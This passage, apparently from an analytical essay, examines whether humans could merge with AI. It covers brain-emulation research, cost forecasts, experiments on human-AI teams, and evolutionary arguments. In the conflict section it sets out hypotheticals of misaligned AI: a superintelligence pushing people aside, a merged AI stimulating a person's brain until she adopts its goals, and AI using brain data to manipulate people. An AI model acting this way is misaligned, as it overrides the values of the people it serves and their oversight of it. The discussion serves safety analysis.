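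Aaronson asks how anyone would decide that a microchip was functionally equivalent to the neuron it replaced. The patient's button is also a weaker test of this than it looks, because patients can report only what they notice at the time. A chip that handled signals correctly but changed its connections by the wrong rule could pass on the day of the operation and cause trouble months later.

A biological brain might also be replaced without being copied. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argued that a biological brain has a fixed capacity, so if an enhanced person kept getting smarter, the growth would come from the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. This resembles Sotala and Valpola's exocortex. It would not require a map of every neuron, but it would require a far better interface than any described so far. Old memories might stay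 in the biological tissue unless the person used them often enough for the machine to learn them.

### What researchers have mapped and modelled

| Animal | Neurons | Human brain has | Wiring map | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 285 million times as many | Complete | Basic movement, no learning |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 860,000 times as many | Imaged; corrections unfinished in 2025 | Eye movements, holding position in moving water |
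| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | 610,000 times as many | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 times as many | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | – | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Whole-brain scale, with estimated wiring |

The fruit fly is the largest adult animal whose brain wiring researchers have mapped completely. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, which took 33 person-years of manual correction. Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with only one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain a good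 deal of behaviour. But the model's neurons did not fire until stimulated, and it left out learning.

The largest map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which is slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain has but roughly ten times as many synapses. People had fully corrected the computer's tracing of only about 2% of the neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, they had corrected 104 cells out of some 16,000.

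In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the model's size as more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also control a virtual fly's body. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that the fly brain model is in control, since the software that links the brain to the body may produce much of the movement.

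A map of the more than 166,000 neurons in the male fly's central nervous system followed, and enthusiasts soon used it to play video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The system that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one track, couldn't play others and made little use of its visual input.

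Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, many local circuits share control of the fly's behavior, which challenges the idea that the brain directs everything. If the same holds for people, an upload might need a model of the spinal cord and body as well as the brain.

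Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, have run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. It used about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. Computers are therefore approaching the necessary size, but the model contains almost no information about how that person's neurons connect.

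### Cost and timing

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the computing needed to emulate a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. A small rack of modern chips can reach the low end, but the high end is nearly 600 billion times the capacity of El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Researchers still don't know how much detail is necessary, but most now consider data a bigger obstacle than computing.

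| Task | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Map a mouse brain | $100 million over about five years (Schons) | New microscopy, protein labels and automated correction work at scale |
| Emulate a mouse | About $1 billion, in the 2030s; possibly ten times the cost and ten years later (Schons) | An emulation of a much smaller brain succeeds first |
| Scan a human brain | $4 billion to $100 billion (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*) | Low end: faster light microscopes. High end: today's electron microscopes |
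| Find the rules of learning | $100 million to $10 billion (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*) | Between one million and 100 million measurements are enough |
| Emulate a human | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s; possibly ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later (Schons) | Smaller emulations succeed, and the result is a generic brain |

The last assumption matters most for merging. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation wouldn't have any particular person's memories or personality, and nobody could use it to upload themselves even if it arrived on time.

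Other forecasts are similarly distant. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran thousands of simulated futures using uncertain estimates. If emulation was possible at all, the model gave it a 10% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 50% chance before 2059. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the model assumed computing would soon stop getting cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a timescale of a few decades. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* is more pessimistic, describing a synapse-level map of a human brain as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible. It proposes combining detailed samples, statistics and MRI scans. That could produce a useful medical model, but most of the connections that distinguish one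 person's brain from another's would be guesses.

The field has fallen short of expectations before. The EU's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. It adopted goals from an earlier project called Blue Brain, several of which proved harder to reach than expected, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report's website.

### Why superintelligence may come first

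AI is improving much faster. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI's "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

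*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that researchers' capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The best optical recordings now take about 20 million readings per second, 20 from each of one million cells. Recording a whole human brain would require about 17 trillion readings per second, which is roughly 85 years away at that growth rate. If the number of electrodes on implants grew at the same rate, implants would need nearly 80 years to match the connection between the brain's two halves.

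These trends measure different things, and either could change. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon doesn't amount to superintelligence. Brain research has also had little money, and fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Funding on that scale would probably bring uploading closer, but uploading would arrive first only if AI progress slowed a great deal or brain research sped up enormously. The memo forecasts that AI able to match people across most intellectual work will probably arrive within five to ten years, well before any human upload.

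AI has already removed much of the work of correcting wiring maps, and superintelligent AI could do the rest of the neuroscience by designing experiments, writing simulations and directing laboratory robots. The memo estimates that with its help and about $10 billion of equipment, a human upload might take as little as six months, and more realistically over a year. Even then, lab-grown neurons would need months to mature before anyone could test how they learn. Researchers would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before risking a person, and preparing a human brain for scanning would take several weeks no matter how many machines they had.

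Schons doubts that AI will speed things up that much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps. Many require handling fragile tissue, and people learn some of the skills only through years of practice. A superintelligence with good robots might overcome the shortage of skill, and it could run thousands of experiments at once. The final check would be harder to shorten. Observing one year in the life of an upload running at five times human speed would take about ten weeks, and some faults might take longer to appear.

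Superintelligence could shorten the wait for uploading from decades to a year or two, but it would have to come first. Even a year is a long time if AI keeps improving at its present pace. People who hoped to upload themselves to keep up with AI would start out behind it. They would also depend on it to scan their brains, work out how their synapses learn and judge whether the copy was good enough.

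A long international halt to AI development could reverse the order. The memo gives only about a 1% chance that countries agree on a halt and emulations prove useful for safety. Looser forms of merging can happen without any of this, because a person can come to depend on AI through a screen.

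## Whether the human part would still do useful work

Elon Musk argues that AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it, as summarised in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025). *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) quotes a similar prediction by Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that progress would become too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The hope is that a merged human would keep pace because the AI would be part of them, so whenever engineers improved the AI, the person would improve too.

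This follows almost directly from the definition of a merged human, but it is also true of a chess player who copies a computer's moves, and that player adds nothing to the computer. If the biological part of a merged human also added nothing, anyone who only wanted the work done could use the AI alone. If the biological part slowed the AI down, using the AI alone would be better.

### The cost of a slow partner

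Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how far one slow step holds back a fast system. For a merger, let h be the share of a job that the human still does, measured by how long it would take a person working alone. Let s be how many times faster the AI does the rest. Compared with a person working alone, the pair's speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a job would take a person 100 hours. The person keeps 10% of it, and an AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. The person's part takes 10 hours and the AI's takes 5.4 minutes, so together they finish about 10 times faster than the person would alone. The AI alone would finish the whole job in six minutes.

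| Share left to the human | Speed-up if the AI is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The faster the AI, the more a human slows it down. Someone who does 1% of the work reduces the speed of an AI that is 10 times faster than a person by only 8%, but reduces the speed of one that is a million times faster by 99.99%. A better brain implant would not help much if people can only make deliberate choices at around ten bits per second. Uploading would help more. If the human part ran at five times human speed, roughly the limit for an emulation on today's chips, the pair in the 100-hour example would be about 48 times faster than a person instead of 10.

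The formula assumes that the human and the AI take turns. But while the human was thinking, the AI could work on anything that didn't depend on the human's answer, so its total output might fall much less than its speed on any one job.

The formula also covers only speed, and finishing quickly is no use if the AI has done the wrong thing. The human's share of the work might be judging which goals are worth pursuing, which need not take long. If someone spent 10 hours deciding what they wanted, and the AI then did work that would take a person 100,000 hours, the human's share would be about 0.01%. The pair would be around 909 times faster than a person, only 9% slower than the AI alone. So a human who sets a direction and then leaves the AI to work barely slows it down. However, that person is in much the same position as a client, who has little need for a physical link between their brain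 and the AI.

### Chess with computers

Chess players were among the first people to combine their abilities with a machine's. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 1998 he played such a match against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. They drew 3–3, because the computers cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

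In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak human with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone. The amateurs were skilled at directing their programs to look deeper into the right positions.

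That skill was valuable only while the programs had weaknesses that people could spot, and today's programs have far fewer. Correspondence players may take days over a move and consult any program they like, and at the top level nearly all of their games now end in draws. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, so these results don't prove that the humans add nothing. But a person who understands chess now has very little room to beat someone who simply trusts the program. Chess also has a fixed goal, so nobody needs to judge what the program should be used to achieve.

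### Experiments on human-AI teams

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the 370 resulting comparisons in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in standard deviations. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone.

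The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

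In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. They also found some sign that people add more when creating content than when choosing between options. The gain in creative tasks was 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons it could have been chance.

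Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically did 30 trials in one session without practice and never found out whether they had been right. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, combinations in which people got this feedback and saw the AI's explanations tended to beat the better partner working alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. This compares different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. In three studies with data on individual trials, people who had useful signals learned to side with the AI when it performed better. Learning to defer this way stops people from making the AI's results worse but doesn't by itself improve them.

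Most of the 2024 evidence concerned older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with unusual results left out. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation. Because peer-reviewed experiments take time to appear, many of them tested models much weaker than today's.

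In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why people add so little. They gave the same questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model alone got 68.9% right, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. A system that chose between the two according to how confident each was scored 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a system that always chose correctly could have reached nearly 78%. The actual system couldn't identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People beat the model on only one of the nine sets of questions, which involved detecting deception, and they did so by a single question.

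Other studies show people improving on AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 55.5% alone and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71% alone, but GPT-4o working with a person scored higher than either. People also improved on questions the model couldn't solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models diagnosed more accurately than groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors and the models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

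Even if a human and an AI make different mistakes, combining their answers helps only if the weaker partner is right often enough. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined forecasts made separately by the best human forecaster in a tournament about new ventures and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined forecasts were no better than Gemini's alone, and no other pairing of a human and a model showed a benefit. People might have done better if they had discussed their forecasts with the model. Still, the room for improvement shrinks as AI gets better. If an AI answers 99% of questions correctly, even a perfect human partner can add only one percentage point.

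The people in all of these experiments were separate from the AI, and a merged human might work with it more effectively. For example, an implant might detect that someone had noticed a problem before they could explain it, and the AI could learn when to act on such signals. This could solve the problem that caused Xu and colleagues' system to fail. But the AI would then decide when to use the human part's input, and it would have less reason to do so as its own mistakes became rarer.

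### Selection against human parts

A useless human part could survive if nothing pushed it out, but Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition might. He imagined uploads who could buy skills as separate software modules. An upload might start with arithmetic, then buy a module that put its thoughts into words, and finally one that managed its life according to its goals. Uploads who preferred to think for themselves would be like people who grow their own vegetables because they enjoy it, even though it costs more. More efficient systems would gradually acquire most of the resources, and the economy could end up full of complex, productive systems that were not conscious.

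In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the minds survive but lose most of what makes their lives worth living. People evolved to enjoy humour, games, art and friendship because these helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. Such activities might not help in a future economy, where the most successful minds could be those that did nothing but work. Bostrom presented both scenarios as dangers to guard against and did not claim that either was inevitable.

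For this kind of selection to work, some merged systems must keep more of the human than others, their copies or successors must inherit the difference, and the systems that keep less must gain resources faster. How quickly the human part disappears then depends on how much it slows growth. If two systems start out equal and the human part slows one's growth by 1%, that system will have doubled in size 99 times when the other has doubled 100 times, and will be half as large. Limited resources would prevent that many doublings, so such a small handicap might never matter much.

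Having to wait for a human would handicap a system much more than having to support one. According to the formula, if a human does 1% of the work beside an AI that is 1,000 times faster, the pair works at only 91 times human speed. If growth kept pace with working speed, a rival without a human would double 11 times while the pair doubled once, and would end up about 1,000 times larger.

Selection can also hold a partnership together. Rainey (2023) suggests in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a human and an AI could become a single evolutionary individual if children inherited copies of their parents' AI and each human-AI pair succeeded or failed as a unit. The partners would become more dependent on each other over time. Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since developed the idea in *PNAS*, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and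 AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

Rainey illustrates the principle with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Researchers put equal numbers of both into each of 60 small wells, so that every well looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half the communities and used samples from each of the rest to start two new ones. When they chose at random which communities to keep, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains survived.

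In a merger, the human part would be like the slower-growing strain. It would survive if success depended on something only a human could supply, or if someone kept choosing pairs that included a human, as the researchers kept choosing yellow. Once AI could do all the work, competition over output alone would meet neither condition. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) describes a similar process among separate AI systems, in which variants that keep more resources for themselves spread unless someone penalises them.

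### What happened to mitochondria

The closest biological parallel to such a merger began well over a billion years ago, when a bacterium came to live inside another cell. Its descendants are mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* compares brain-computer interfaces to this event and describes mitochondria as a kind of technology for the host cell. In that comparison, humans are the host and AI is the useful addition, but if AI did most of the thinking, the human part might be more like the mitochondrion.

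Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, write that 1,000 to 3,000 of a bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus as it evolved into mitochondria. Mitochondria now import most of their proteins, which the cell makes from genes in the nucleus. The bacterium's descendants survived in enormous numbers, but the host gained control of them. A human mind that handed its functions to an AI one at a time could likewise survive without keeping much independence.

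In some single-celled organisms that live with little oxygen, the mitochondria have shrunk, and in some species they no longer produce any energy. Most of these species kept the remnants because the cell still needed them to assemble the iron-sulphur clusters that certain proteins require. In the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*, this assembly seems to have moved elsewhere in the cell. Its remnant probably survives because it makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form protective cysts.

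A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria completely. It acquired bacterial genes that assemble the iron-sulphur clusters in the main body of the cell, which left the mitochondrion without an essential job. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* that two related species had lost theirs too, and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* offers further support, because *Monocercomonoides* had the fewest proteins that looked mitochondrial of 203 species with complex cells, with 23, or about 0.1% of its total.

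The comparison gives some support to the view that a human part could last. Mitochondria that lost their best-known function survived because they still did something the cell needed, even if it was obscure. A human part might likewise survive because the law required a person to approve certain decisions. Complete loss of mitochondria is also extremely rare. Karnkowska and Hampl attribute this to the many separate steps involved, since a cell must first replace or stop needing everything its mitochondria do.

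But evolution cannot plan those steps. *Monocercomonoides* happened to acquire the right genes from bacteria, whereas an engineer could list every function the human part still served and build a replacement for each. The rarity of the loss in nature is therefore weak evidence that a human part would be safe from deliberate redesign.

### Reasons to keep a human part

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whom Mohseni cites, expects AI to remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because humans will set its goals. If he is right, the human part of a merger would still have the job of choosing goals, no matter how intelligent the AI part became, because finding the best way to achieve a goal doesn't establish whether the goal is worth having.

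But people also need help working out what they want. Erler and Müller describe proposals for AI advisers that would work out what a person's own stated values imply. Such an adviser could understand the consequences better than the person did, so following its advice would often be sensible. Over time, though, the person might approve goals that the AI had in effect written. Other researchers have proposed an adviser that asks probing questions, as Socrates did, so that the person does more of the thinking. That would protect the human's role better, but it would also take more of the human's time, which the bottleneck formula penalises.

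Stewart thinks the human contribution is feeling. He argues that people understand what suffering means because their nervous systems let them experience it, and that no machine could have such a system, even in simulation. On this view, only biological beings could develop an ethics that was more than an imitation, so removing the biological part would be a mistake and an upload would not be an adequate substitute. Stewart mostly asserts that machines can't feel, rather than demonstrating it. He also accepts that AI may surpass people on almost every other measure. Even if he is right about feeling, that would give people a good reason to keep the biological part, but it would not stop systems without one from outcompeting them.

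A simpler reason to keep the human part is that it belongs to the person who owns the system. People don't usually ask whether they are productive enough to deserve to go on existing, and a merged human would want the AI to serve them. The brain itself could add little to the system's power use, since it runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can use 700. The owner could let the AI work at full speed and enjoy the results. But the AI would then act on its own most of the time. The two would be close to being separate agents again, so the most efficient way to keep the human might be to undo most of the merger.

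Owners could take a more active role if competition were weak enough for slower systems to survive. Bostrom thought that, under some conditions, this would require a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of minds prospered. If the policy covered only some countries, systems elsewhere could still drop their human parts and grow faster than the ones that kept them.

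## Whether merging would prevent conflict between humans and AI

Merging might be worthwhile if it were safer than building an AI that works alone, even if the merged human were slower. Several of the best-known supporters of merging make this argument. They fear that a superintelligence with its own aims would push people aside, and they expect an AI that was part of a person to treat people better.

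### The case for one team

Altman feared that humans and AI would fight for dominance because only one species can be dominant, so he wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

Elon Musk has made a similar case since at least 2017, when he wrote that he wanted Neuralink to "avoid AI becoming other" (Shen 2017, *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*). He points out in Axios' *Elon Musk* that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats. He thinks AI could do the same to humans. He also hopes that "symbiosis" with AI would spread intelligence widely enough to prevent a monopoly.

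In April 2026 Musk repeated the argument while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He also testified that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* adds that he expected symbiosis to produce an AI that was better for humanity.

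Musk's complaint about bandwidth is part of this argument. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes his 2024 estimate that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. At one bit per character, that is at most about 17,000 words. Someone that slow could hardly supervise a machine that exchanged trillions of bits per second, so Musk wants a faster link to keep people involved.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested merging in a 2023 essay that mainly proposed speeding up inventions that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers. In a 2024 interview with the charity 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI improves much faster than humans do and will end up far ahead, which could lead to human extinction or a totalitarian government. Even if people avoided both, he thought they would become pets with no say over the future, because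 whoever left all their decisions to machines would beat anyone who didn't. If a superintelligence is going to run the world, he would prefer a human one.

Buterin's later statements are milder. BlockTempo reproduces a January 2025 post in which he wrote that "AI done right is mecha suits for the human mind", referring to fictional robots that a person controls from inside. In March 2026, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) compared good AI to a bicycle for the mind, as opposed to a car whose passenger goes to sleep. A cyclist can get off, so this describes a well-designed tool more than a merger. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that he has also criticised the rush to build AI that acts with minimal supervision and called more human input "better for safety".

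These proposals assume that separate agents with rival aims come into conflict, that merging would give humans and AI the same aims, and that those aims would be human ones.

### Whether separate minds would clash

Altman's reasoning applies only to things that just one side can have. Dominance is one of them, but an AI might not want to dominate anyone. Two sides can divide land, energy or computing power.

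Musk's comparison with primates is harder to answer. People took the gorillas' forests because they wanted the land and didn't care enough about gorillas to leave it alone, not because both species wanted to rule. A superintelligence that needed a lot of land and energy, for whatever purpose, could treat people the same way. How much people could keep by bargaining would depend on what they could offer or withhold.

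But people could have cared about gorillas without merging with them. The members of Altman's team need to care about one another, and they could do that as separate beings. Alignment is researchers' term for how much an AI's goals include what is good for humans. People don't need to merge with a well-aligned superintelligence to be safe from it.

Buterin also gives a reason for merging that applies even if AI is friendly. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he had enjoyed being a child and could imagine enjoying a life in which wiser beings took care of everything. Buterin replied that many people with enough money to retire keep working because they want to do bigger and better things. Merging might give such people a part in the future, but that benefit is separate from preventing conflict.

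Merging with one AI would also leave every other AI unchanged. Wiblin argued that competition would eliminate the human part of a merged system unless governments banned AI that worked alone. He asked which would fly from New York to London faster, an aeroplane or an aeroplane built around a bird. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence involves politics and deception, which humans evolved to handle. He added that developers already build AI around humans in a sense, by training it on what humans have written and filmed. He conceded that competition might still favour minds that were less and less conscious.

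If merging is safe only under a ban on independent superintelligence, the ban provides much of the safety. Buterin's best response is that merging could make such a ban easier to pass. If brain-computer interfaces attracted billions of dollars, their makers and investors would have a financial reason to argue that AI separate from humans is dangerous. But they might also oppose limits on merged systems.

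### Whose aims would change

Strad, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses a common hope that if an AI became part of people, its motives would be tied to theirs more strongly than programming could achieve. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it. A connection wouldn't guarantee that, because two people can talk all day and still want different things, and good communication can also help one deceive the other.

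A merger could also produce shared aims by changing the human. Suppose a woman who wants to protect a forest merges with an AI that wants to build data centres. The AI learns to stimulate her brain so that she feels calm and satisfied whenever she considers a new building site. After a year she sincerely wants the data centres too. The two no longer disagree, and she would say the merger had gone well, but the aim they now share is the AI's original one.

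Altman gave a mild example from his own life, writing that he had "a very hard time resisting" what algorithms prompted him to do and had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. If this was the start of the merge, as he claimed, the change was in the human's behaviour. The algorithms were far weaker than a superintelligence and could reach his brain only through a screen.

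A closer link could help with alignment by improving AI's understanding of what people want. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI with enough data from someone's brain might describe what they want better than they can. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words, and a brain link might let AI learn some of it. That could prevent harm from misunderstanding, but an AI can understand what someone wants without caring whether they get it. If the AI had other goals, the same data would help it manipulate that person.

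Some merger designs might give an AI a reason to protect the person it merged with. If the AI stopped working when that person died, it would try to keep them alive. But it would not need to keep them free or preserve their values, and it would benefit from finding a way to run without them.

Other safeguards would limit the merger. An interface that only read brain signals couldn't directly stimulate a new desire, and a person who could switch the AI off might notice a problem and act in time. Merging slowly would also let people start with a weak AI and stop if they disliked the effects. But Altman noted that gradual processes are hard to notice, and someone whose aims had shifted might no longer want to stop. A person who can more reliably step back and overrule the AI also remains more separate from it as an agent.

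### Human faults with greater abilities

Even if the human's aims prevailed, other people might not be safe. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Beren (2025) points out that people already have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status. Some are skilled at deception and betrayal, and wealth and power tend to make people worse over time. A merged human with these faults could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI.

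Merged humans could also fight one another. Altman's "one team" treats humanity as a single side, but people who merged separately would still belong to rival companies, countries and religions. Spreading intelligence widely, as Musk hopes to do, would partly address this, since no single person could then easily dominate the rest. Whether that balance lasted would depend on how each person's abilities grew.

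Buterin explained the problem in terms of competing AI systems. If everyone's abilities double at the same steady rate, whoever is 11% ahead stays 11% ahead. If greater ability also speeds up further improvement, the lead widens. For example, suppose ability grows in proportion to its own square. Someone who starts with ability *a* then has, after time *t*:

ability = *a* / (1 − *at*)

If two merged humans start at 1 and 0.9, the follower is at about 4.7 when the leader reaches 10, and at only 8.3 when the leader reaches 100. By then, an 11% lead has become a twelvefold one. Limits on energy and hardware would eventually end such growth, but perhaps too late for the follower.

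### Whom to upload first

The danger would be greatest with the first upload, who might have no equals. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expected uploads to become superintelligent quickly, through their own efforts or other people's modifications. They compared choosing the first upload to deciding what sort of god to have.

They proposed recruiting volunteers from around the world, aged 21 to 65. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, happy with life, averse to conflict and not strongly motivated by power. They would exclude people with serious brain injuries, convictions for violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses. They would also exclude the project's own researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part.

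Candidates would provide basic information and then take personality tests made tedious to discourage anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The researchers could watch their daily behavior, and the candidates would have time to change their minds.

This would probably be better than letting the richest or most impatient person go first. But an ambitious candidate could behave well for a year, and even a sincere one might change after becoming more powerful than everyone else. Using psychiatric diagnoses to judge who is dangerous would also flag many harmless people and miss many dangerous ones.

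Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could restrain anyone who behaved badly. Different people would be better than copies of one person, because the copies would all start with the same faults. But if the whole group started to value its own interests over everyone else's, its members might cooperate against the rest of humanity.

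They also asked what would happen if an upload refused to work. The original person might have signed a contract, but the upload would not have, and ending its existence could amount to killing someone. An overseer who would never switch an upload off would have given up an important safeguard.

### A known starting point

The best reason to trust an upload over an AI is that people have long experience with human minds. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes humans as "pre-aligned" in ways machines aren't, because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. An accurate copy of a kind person should start out kind, whereas developers can't yet verify which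 motives training has given an AI.

Beren thinks this advantage is small. In his view, people learn their moral ideals mostly through language and culture, and language models have learned them too. The innate part of human motivation includes many of the selfish drives that people want AI to lack. This is a fair point about understanding morality, but a person who understands fairness can still cheat. Most people also feel some concern for others, which gives others a reason to trust them beyond their understanding of morality.

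Beren also argues that AIs would be easier to control than biologically enhanced humans. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning, restore an earlier version and test thousands of copies, none of which they could do with a living person. Uploads would avoid some of these problems because they are software.

| | Trained AI | Upload | Biologically enhanced person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives at the start | Come from training and are hard to verify | Those of the original person, if the copy is good | Human, but different in each person |
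| Reading its thoughts | Partly possible | Every signal is available, but most would be hard to interpret | Barely possible, and the person would notice |
| Restoring an earlier version | Easy | Technically easy, but ethically serious | Impossible |
| Making exact copies | Easy | Technically easy, but ethically serious | Impossible, since even clones develop differently |

An upload would therefore have familiar motives, and others would have more practical ways to control it than they have with a living person. But it would become less familiar as it changed. Nobody has experience with a person who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone they know or can edit their own desires. The known starting point would help only if the upload changed slowly and others checked each change.

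### Making people smarter and waiting

Some alignment researchers want to enhance people biologically before anyone builds superintelligence, so that the enhanced people can try to solve the alignment problem. This differs from merging because their brains would contain no AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI capable of solving the problem would already be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer.

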